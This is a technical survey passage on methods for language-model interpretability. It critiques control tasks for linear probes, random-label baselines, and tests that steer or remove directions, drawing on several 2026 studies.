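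Nobody has shown that this mechanism produces the XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B, and his control experiment with shuffled weights counts against the simplest version of it, in which random weights are enough. The theorem may not apply to that network, because it covers a single, sufficiently wide layer that receives a few active features directly. In LLaMA, attention must first move information about both words to the full stop, along with information about the rest of the sentence. Comparing many pairs of features in a trained model would be a more direct test. If interference is responsible, XORs should be easiest to read for pairs that affect many of the same neurons.

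## Random-label and other controls in language model probe studies

A probe for one property can score well by using other information, such as label frequency, a token's position in the text, or a related property. A control tests one of these explanations and usually doesn't rule out the others. Several studies from 2026 present their random-label test as a control task in the sense of Hewitt and Liang, who gave every occurrence of a word type the same random label. In some of these studies, no item appears in both the training and test data, so the control can't detect memorization.

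### Control tasks in which nothing recurs

*Cosine Misleads* examines vision-language models that generate a few intermediate vectors between processing an image and answering a question about it. Linear probes predicted the correct answer, from A to D, using one activation per question. The control replaced the answers to the 191 questions with random letters. The researchers tested the probes on a fifth of the questions at a time, after training them on the rest.

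The random letters are therefore example-level labels. The paper attributes any score above chance on this control to the probe's capacity, but even a probe with unlimited capacity would average 25%.

The random letters also don't match the frequencies of the real answers. Each letter is equally likely in the control, but the correct answer is A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23. Always answering A is therefore right 37% of the time on the real task and about 25% of the time on the control, which gives a selectivity of about 12 points without using any activations. The paper reports selectivity above 25 points for the activation that produces the answer. In the weakest of the five models, the probe on this activation scored 48.7%, only 11.5 points more than always answering A. Shuffling the real answers among the questions would have preserved their frequencies.

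To detect memorization, the control would need to assign its random letters by something that recurs, such as the object a question asks about, so that every question about the same object gets the same letter.

A more informative comparison in the paper used probes trained on the average activation of the question's tokens, which the model computes before it generates the intermediate vectors. In one model these probes scored 62.2%, compared with 64.9% for the probe on the answer-producing activation, so nearly all of that accuracy was available earlier. In another model the scores were 54.4% and 69.1%.

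### Random labels tied to position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed a random-label control for a particular shortcut. They took the activation at each token of a chain of thought, the steps a language model writes before its final answer, and inserted it into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not.

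Linear probes then predicted this label from the activation. The experiment used 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. Each question's activations were either all in the training set or all in the test set. The average AUC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore beat chance by reading an activation's position and nothing else. Shuffling all the labels would not reveal this, because the shuffle also destroys the relationship between position and label. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two other controls:

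- The **origin control** gives each position in the chain one random label, which is the same for every question. Position takes the place of word type in Hewitt and Liang's control task.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at the twelfth token recover the answer, 30% still have that label after the shuffle, but they come from random questions.

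| Model and layer | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Mean within-position selectivity was 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Scores on this control were close to 0.5, so differences in success rate between positions explain little of the probes' performance.

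The origin control measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions. The chains had at most 400 tokens and LLaMA's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe could ordinarily fit any labelling of the positions if the activations at each position were the same for every question. The AUC of 0.615 suggests that they vary too much between questions for the probe to do so.

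Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 task-model combinations, but only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgment task, where the probe's AUC was 0.52.

These controls don't rule out that the probes are detecting easy questions. Activations from an easy question may recover the answer more often wherever they occur in the chain. The within-position shuffle breaks the link between questions and labels, so a probe that detects only easy questions would still have high selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this, since it preserves the question's success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the probes were no better on tasks that the models answered more accurately, but they compared tasks rather than individual questions.

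### Probes that fit the training data and fail on new words

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained probes on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or pluralizing a noun. The probes were small nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units that scored every token in the model's vocabulary. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the ten highest-scoring. Nadaf tested six models at every other layer, training on 80% of the input words and testing on the rest.

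Of the 591 probes that scored at least 95% on the training words, 165 scored at least 50% on the new words and the other 426 scored below 10%, so training accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to accuracy on new words.

Control tasks are for probes that pass an ordinary held-out test by memorizing. Nadaf describes this gap as exactly what control tasks were designed to detect, but the 426 probes failed the held-out test, which requires no random labels.

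A low score on new words also doesn't show that the activations lack the answer. Most nouns have their own plural, so the correct token for a new noun is usually one that the probe never had to produce in training. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, Nadaf's probes scored zero on plurals at every layer tested. Yet when Nadaf applied the model's own output layer to intermediate activations, the correct token was among the top ten for 90% of the inputs at the best layer. Some of the 426 failures may therefore come from the design of the test.

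For the control, Nadaf gave each input word a random answer from the same task and used that answer for all eight phrasings of the prompt. These labels are type-level, but the test contains only new words, so memorizing the labels does not help the probe. The control instead measures how often a probe can succeed by guessing common answers.

When the task is to name an object's colour, a probe with ten guesses can list all the common colours without using the activation, because there are only about eight. Random labels revealed this shortcut. The probes scored 82–88% on the real labels and 88–99% on the random ones.

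Nadaf's experiment can't support the conclusion that the activations contain no recoverable information about a particular object's colour, because listing the common colours already scores close to the maximum. The test set also had only 17 objects, so each one changes the score by about six points. Counting only the probe's first choice would be a better test.

The control gives stronger support to a positive result. When the task was to name a word's category, such as "bird" for "sparrow", the best probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 94% on new words, while its control scored 17%. Neither memorized words nor common answers can explain this difference. But the probes were nonlinear, so the result does not show that a linear probe could read the category.

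### Position, surface features and an untrained network

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested several simpler explanations for a probe's success. They used Qwen3-32B as an agent handling simulated customer-service requests for a shop. The agent calls software tools, for example to find a customer's account and then fetch an order. They counted a later call as dependent on an earlier one if the earlier call's output and the later call's input shared at least four consecutive characters.

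The data came from 105 conversations with 1,129 pairs of calls, of which 286 were dependent. The probe received the activations recorded just after each of the two calls, averaged over seven layers. This gave 10,240 numbers for each pair, so the probe could ordinarily fit any set of training labels. Sun and Kazakov tested it on one conversation at a time after training it on all the others.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
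|---|---|
| Activations of the trained model | 0.869 |
| The same, with shuffled labels (average of 500 shuffles) | 0.491 |
| The same, with shuffled labels (highest of 500 shuffles) | 0.565 |
| Activations of an untrained model | 0.755 |
| Positions of the two calls | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Activations of the trained model and positions | 0.869 |
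| Activations of the untrained model and positions | 0.738 |

The shuffled labels are example-level, although the paper names them after Hewitt and Liang. None of the 500 shuffles came close to the real score, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. (The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001, but 500 shuffles can support only about 0.002.)

The probe on the untrained model also scored higher with the real labels (AUC 0.755) than with any of 200 shuffled sets. That model's weights were random, so it had learned nothing about tools or customers. Beating shuffled labels is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the property.

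The sequence of calls probably explains the untrained model's score. Conversations in the shop tend to follow a routine of finding the customer, fetching the order and then changing or cancelling it. A classifier given only the positions of the two calls and the total number of calls scored 0.792, higher than the probe on the untrained model. The untrained model's embedding layer, which contains no position information, scored only 0.533. Sun and Kazakov conclude that the signal comes from position information that spreads through the later layers.

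Sun and Kazakov then used conditional probing to measure how much the activations improve on predictions from position alone. Adding the trained model's activations raised the AUC from 0.792 to 0.869, a gain of 0.0775 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127). Adding the untrained model's activations lowered it by 0.053. An ideal probe would ignore useless inputs, so the drop must come from overfitting. They attribute the whole 0.131 difference between these two changes to training. Part of it may reflect overfitting to the untrained model's activations, so the gain of 0.0775 is the safer estimate of what the trained activations contribute.

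The probe's margin over surface features is smaller. A classifier given positions, tool names and measures of text overlap reached 0.830, which is 0.039 below the activation probe. It therefore achieved about nine tenths of the probe's advantage over guessing without using the network's activations. The confidence interval for the difference, from 0.012 to 0.063, excludes zero.

Sun and Kazakov define dependency by text overlap, so a program with the full text could label every pair correctly. Their surface classifier used only 36 summary features, so it is not a ceiling for what text overlap can explain, although they call it one. An activation probe may beat it just by using more detail about the overlapping text.

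Two further results make a stronger case for the probe. Within groups of pairs with the same two tools, its AUC was still 0.774, so it was not just recognizing which tools usually depend on each other. Sun and Kazakov also tried a stricter definition of dependency that counts only complete identifiers, such as a customer's account name, passed from one call to the next. Position then predicted dependency less well (AUC 0.658), while the activation probe reached 0.947. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper reports 286 dependent pairs under the original definition in one place and 414 in another.

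A type-level control would also be possible here. It would give each pair of tool names a fixed random label, to measure how easily the probe can memorize pairs that recur across conversations.

The importance of position varies between datasets. Sun and Kazakov also probed for indirect dependencies, where information passes from one call to another through an intermediate call. In the shop, activations had an AUC of 0.986 and position 0.823. On TaskBench, a dataset in which the model plans all its calls at once, activations scored 0.888 and position 0.891. The activations therefore gave no advantage over knowing the order of the calls on TaskBench, although their AUC would look high compared with a shuffled-label control.

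In the shop data, the probe on the trained model's embedding layer scored 0.205, far below chance. Sun and Kazakov reverse its answers to get 0.795 and conclude that the layer already carries information about dependencies. This result needs particular caution because a score below chance can also come from the way the data are split, as Marks found with statements about cities. Like the trained embedding layer, an untrained one gives each token its own fixed vector, so it should identify tokens about as well, yet its score was close to chance.

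### Keeping training words out of the test

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models are bad at counting letters, such as the p's in "apple". When the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3, many of the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the count from the activations. They used about 1,000 words for each count, and no word appeared in both the training and test sets.

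At the last token of the word, the probes were over 80% accurate in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for how many times a letter occurs in a single token were over 90% accurate in the early layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy stayed below 80%.

Datta and colleagues decided against a control task because memorized labels do not help a probe classify new words. Their reasoning is correct, since control accuracy on new words would be at chance by design.

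Testing a probe on held-out tokens is most convincing when each input is a single token. An untrained network gives each token an unrelated random vector, so training a probe to count a letter in some tokens would not help it count that letter in others. If a probe succeeds on held-out tokens, the model must have learned something related to their spelling.

For whole words the split is less strict, because different words can share tokens. Suppose a model's tokenizer divides "kindness" and "darkness" before "ness". A probe trained on "kindness" can learn that this ending comes with at least two s's, and apply this to "darkness". Datta and colleagues point out that each test word is a new combination of tokens, but a probe can beat chance by recognizing only part of the combination. A word and its plural, which have nearly the same letters, can also fall on opposite sides of the split.

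Word length is another possible shortcut, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. The researchers could test these explanations by keeping related words on the same side of the train-test split and by training a classifier on only the word's length and last token.

### Decodable quantities that determine each other

A probe can generalize to new inputs and still read a different property from the one the researcher intended. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the final 1 and the carry of 2. If a model represents that product, a probe can use it to predict both digits.

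In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested 108 such quantities in two-digit addition and multiplication. They recorded activations at the equals sign in five layers of each of three language models, which gave 1,620 combinations of quantity, layer and model. They used only problems the models answered correctly.

For each combination, they averaged the activations for each value of the quantity and measured how much the averages differed. They called the quantity decodable if, along at least one direction, the averages differed more than they did in 99% of 1,000 random shuffles of the values. By this standard, the quantity was decodable in 89% of the combinations. This is a weaker result than high held-out accuracy, because averages can differ reliably even when individual activations overlap too much for accurate classification.

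The controls shuffled labels across individual examples, so they can only rule out that the activations are unrelated to the quantity. An arbitrary grouping of the numbers from 0 to 99 would probably pass the same test. If a researcher assigned half of the numbers to group A and kept that assignment in every problem, the average activations of the two groups would differ as long as the activations distinguish the numbers clearly enough.

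Kumar and colleagues also compared the directions along which different quantities varied, and found that between 78% and 91% of the pairs overlapped more than random directions would. They describe these pairs as superposed. This overlap is not good evidence that the network had to store unrelated features in overlapping directions, because quantities that determine each other can share directions even if a network has plenty of dimensions.

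To find out which quantity a pattern belonged to, the researchers listed related quantities in advance and removed their directions from the activations. They then checked whether the remaining activations still showed the shape, such as digits arranged around a circle. In 81% of 1,330 tests, the evidence for the shape weakened or did not change, and they classified the shape as inherited from the related quantities. Only 46 cases met all four of their criteria, which included an intervention on the model.

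This control can show that a probe for the carry relies on the product of the last digits, but it can't show that the model doesn't use the carry. Some quantities always fail the control. For example, the average activation for each final digit is a weighted average of the average activations for the products that end in it, so removing the directions for the products also removes the directions for the digit.

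### A worked protocol for one probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents which animals eat meat, and builds a dataset of 200 carnivores and 200 herbivores, with 20 sentences about each animal. The researcher records the 4,096-dimensional activation from layer 20 at the last token of each animal's name. A linear probe trained on 15 sentences per animal reaches 97% accuracy on the other five.

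The researcher then runs the following tests. The tests on new animals use 320 animals for training and 80 for testing, except the last test, which uses a smaller set.

| Test | Invented result | What it supports | Result that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random label for every sentence | 50% | There is no sign of a fault in the procedure | 60% would suggest a leak between training and test data |
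| One random label per animal, tested on new sentences | 96% | The original 97% could come from recognizing the animals | 60% would mean that the probe can memorize few animals |
| Real labels, tested on new animals | 85% | Carnivores have something in common that a linear probe can read | 50% would suggest that the probe had only memorized animals |
| New animals, using only the spelling and frequency of the name | 60% | These features explain only part of the 85% | 85% would leave no evidence that the activations add anything |
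| New animals, using an untrained copy of the model | 51% | The model acquired the information in training | 70% would point to shared tokens, such as "lion" in "sea lion" |
| New animals, using the trained model's embedding layer | 83% | The information was already available before any context | 60% would suggest that later layers made it easier to read |
| New wild animals, after training only on wild animals | 74% | The probe reads more than the difference between wild and farm animals | 50% would suggest that it had relied on that difference |

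The 96% accuracy for one random label per animal is unsurprising, because there are only 400 animals and 4,096 dimensions. Adding thousands of animals would make memorization harder.

The number of animals also determines how precise the results are. The 80 test animals have 1,600 sentences, but the probe will usually give the same answer for every sentence about an animal. The test therefore effectively has about 80 independent examples, which gives the 85% a margin of error of about eight points. The two-point difference from the embedding layer is too small to show that layer 20 adds anything.

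Random labels are still useful in the test on new animals because they show how much scores vary by chance. If the researcher repeatedly assigns random labels to the animals, most scores should fall between about 39% and 61%, far below the real score of 85%.

From these results, the researcher could report that a linear probe can tell carnivores from herbivores among animals it was not trained on, that its accuracy depends on what the model learned, and that the difference between wild and farm animals does not fully explain that accuracy. The researcher could not attribute the information to layer 20, because a probe on the embedding layer did almost as well. Showing that the model uses the probe's direction when it answers questions about what animals eat would require an intervention.

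## Interventions on directions found by probes

Suppose the probe for carnivores passes every test in the worked protocol. The model could still compute whether an animal eats meat and store the answer along a direction that no later weights respond to. The probe would then be accurate on new animals even though the direction it found had no effect on the model's output. Selectivity can't detect this, because it depends only on activations and labels. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and see what happens to the output.

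*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured the effect on word prediction. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property affected word prediction. Nadaf's study of function vectors describes the reverse mismatch, where steering works but probes fail.

### Removing a direction and adding one

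To remove the direction of a unit vector u, researchers subtract the activation's component along it and let the rest of the network run on the result:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

To steer the network, they add a vector v with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Any change to an activation can disturb a network, so both tests need a comparison with random directions.

| Result, compared with random directions | What it supports | What remains open |
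|---|---|---|
| Removal changes the behaviour | The behaviour depends on activity along this direction | Whether that activity carries the probed property or something that overlaps with it |
| Removal changes nothing | The network can do without this direction | Whether it uses the same information stored elsewhere |
| Addition changes the behaviour as predicted | Activity along this direction can produce the behaviour | Whether the network normally produces it this way |
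| Addition changes nothing | This vector does not control the behaviour at this layer and strength | Whether another vector, layer or strength would |

Adding or removing a direction can give clear results. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a language direction to a Qwen model's activations switched its output from English to text with 99.4% Chinese characters. A random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a direction reduced the number of responses showing a behaviour the researchers call derailing from 21 of 50 to 9. When they fitted the direction to the other half of their data, the number fell from 23 to 5. They removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can restore a direction removed at only one. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour.

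Removing a direction can also have the opposite of the expected effect. Interventions in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had suggested that copying harmed a small model's performance. Removing a direction that distinguished repeated items from new ones could therefore plausibly have improved performance, but it made performance worse.

### Many directions with similar accuracy

In a wide network, accuracy often can't determine which direction to test. The probe in *Before the Choice* had 2,752 more parameters than training examples, so even matching a target score exactly on every example would leave that many degrees of freedom. Two probes can therefore agree on all the training data and point in nearly perpendicular directions. The training method determines which one results, usually through its penalty on large weights.

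Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, varied this penalty for a logistic-regression probe on Gemma-2-9B. They described each probe using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about four of the 30 dictionary features with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe were still in the top 30 under the strongest penalty. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) similarly found that three standard methods gave different directions, all of which separated the classes cleanly.

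Some of these directions may have no effect on the network. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a tiny, accidental covariance.

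One experiment used linear probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations, with 8,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions. The intervention replaced one person's component along a direction with another person's, to test whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match the second person's. Another direction was trained specifically to produce this change.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the intervention | Angle to the direction trained for intervention |
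|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained for intervention | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The model's error without any intervention was also 13.7, so the most accurate probe on these data had found a direction with almost no effect. Testing on held-out data would have revealed the problem, because this probe's error on new people was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalized probe. But in a small transformer with 64 dimensions, the unpenalized probe was about ten times better even on held-out data, and steering with it still did almost nothing. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty based on intervention results, so a researcher who chooses it based on accuracy may find a different direction.

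The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best direction for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three language models, starting with the mean difference, which runs from the average activation of one class to that of the other. Directions further along the range increasingly avoided variation within each class. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect when both disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

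The two-feature example from Garg and colleagues shows why a good probe can be a poor steering vector. In the example, (1, 0) represents "cat", (0.8, 0.6) represents "happy", and the probe for "cat" is (1, −4/3). Adding (1, 0) to an activation adds one unit of "cat" and nothing else. Adding the probe's vector raises "cat" by 2.8 units but lowers "happy" by 2.2. Removing the probe's direction from the activation for "cat" turns it into (0.64, 0.48), which is the activation for "happy" at 80% strength. A control with random directions might not reveal either problem, because a random direction would affect "happy" differently.

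Successful steering does not identify a unique direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that if adding a vector v_0 has no effect on the output, v and v + v_0 steer equally well, at least for small changes. In two models, adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector made little difference to traits such as politeness. Two ways of extracting a sentiment vector from Llama-3.1-8B gave directions with a cosine of −0.54 but similar measured effects. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two partly opposite vectors would also look equivalent if neither changed the sentiment much.

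### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to turn the detection of errors into their correction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu sorted the wrong answers into factual errors, broken reasoning and "overthinking", which means that the model answered the question correctly in at least six of its ten attempts but not in this one. (The definition also requires a long response, but nearly all the wrong ones were long.)

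Liu compared logistic-regression probes with contrast directions, which are the differences between the average activations for correct answers and for each kind of error. Liu reports that the probes distinguished the three kinds of error with 51.2% accuracy and the contrast directions with 51.5%, while guessing would score 33.3%. Liu cites cosine similarities of 0.23 to 0.54 as evidence that the two methods find different directions.

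According to an appendix, however, these similarities compare the probes for different errors with one another. The similarities among the contrast directions are 0.79 to 0.86. The probes and contrast directions must differ, since identical directions would have identical similarities, but the paper does not give the angle between a probe and the matching contrast direction. A figure caption also attributes the 51.5% to logistic regression, so the comparison of accuracies may not involve the contrast directions.

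Liu then steered the model with these directions and several variants while it answered 1,273 new questions. None of the 29 settings reliably improved accuracy. Adding the contrast direction for the detected kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Adding the component that all three contrast directions share lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined in detail, so the vectors were not simply too weak. As a further check, Liu used the same code to steer the model towards refusing borderline requests, which raised refusals from 4 of 50 to 9 of 50 at the best setting.

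Removing the contrast direction for overthinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu notes that the direction may overlap with others the model needs for medical reasoning, or the model may need the direction itself.

The model may still use the information even though the interventions failed to correct errors. The probe for overthinking was only 71.6% accurate, while always giving the more common answer scores 66.7%. It also read the activation at the end of the response, after the model had made its mistake. A probe on activations from before the response had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, where chance is 50%. A direction that reflects a completed mistake may not help prevent one, although vectors taken from before the response did not help either.

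Each steering test also had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small improvement. Liu argues that the 29 results together make a missed improvement extremely unlikely, but the tests are not independent because they use the same questions and many similar vectors. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points. This gain is uncertain, since accuracy without steering varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

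### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

Tiwari and colleagues began with a direction that affects behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely about factual statements, using only "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, and removing the probe's direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

To find out which parts of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. If feature i has activity f_i and direction d_i, the score of a probe with weights w is approximately

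w · h ≈ f_1(w · d_1) + f_2(w · d_2) + …

They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w · d_i|, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
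| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen for alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its score three times as much as those high in both rankings but changed only half as many answers. Alignment with the probe's weights is a poor guide to which features matter, partly because it ignores whether a feature is active. Taking activity into account identified features that strongly affected both the probe and the model.

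Removing features did not make the model more honest. In a test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may therefore mainly push the model towards answering "True". The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because some of the additional features had been pushing the other way. Intervening on a whole direction can similarly have little effect because the direction's parts cancel out. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

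### Refitting the probe after removal

Researchers often remove a probe's direction to test whether a network needs a property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether this removes the property. He trained small networks of five kinds, including transformers, on three tasks, such as parity (whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far). After removing the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

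Jiang explains this with an activation that stores a label y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first number, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The network's performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and is unaffected if they use the second. The label is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it. A collapse does show that the network was using the removed copy.

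The choice of direction also affects how much a removal deletes. In Jiang's example, the mean difference between the classes lies along the diagonal, and removing it deletes both copies. With two classes, removing the mean difference always leaves them with the same average activation, so logistic regression with unlimited data could do no better than ignore the activation. Liu's removal test used a mean difference, so it was more thorough in this respect than removing a probe's direction.

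For a stronger test, Jiang used a method from amnesic probing that repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, until no linear probe beats chance or the process reaches a set limit. On parity and a task about combining permutations, removing one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found this way reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while removing as many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The difference between removing one direction and removing all of them may be smaller than these results suggest, because in an appendix Jiang reports losses of 19% and 32% from removing single directions on parity.

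This test becomes harder to interpret when it removes a large share of the layer's dimensions. In a task about nested brackets, Jiang removed 100 of a transformer's 128 dimensions, but removing 100 random directions also eliminated 59% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing 32 directions gave a much clearer comparison, with losses of 83% for the probes' directions and 4% for random ones. Complete removal is harder in wider models. In pretrained models with 768 dimensions, removing up to 256 directions brought the probes down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

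Even complete removal eliminates only the information that linear probes can decode. Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer of one network trained on parity, after which a new probe scored 51.4%, barely above the 50% from guessing. The network still solved the task as well as before, so the answer must have remained in the activation in a form that linear probes could not decode.
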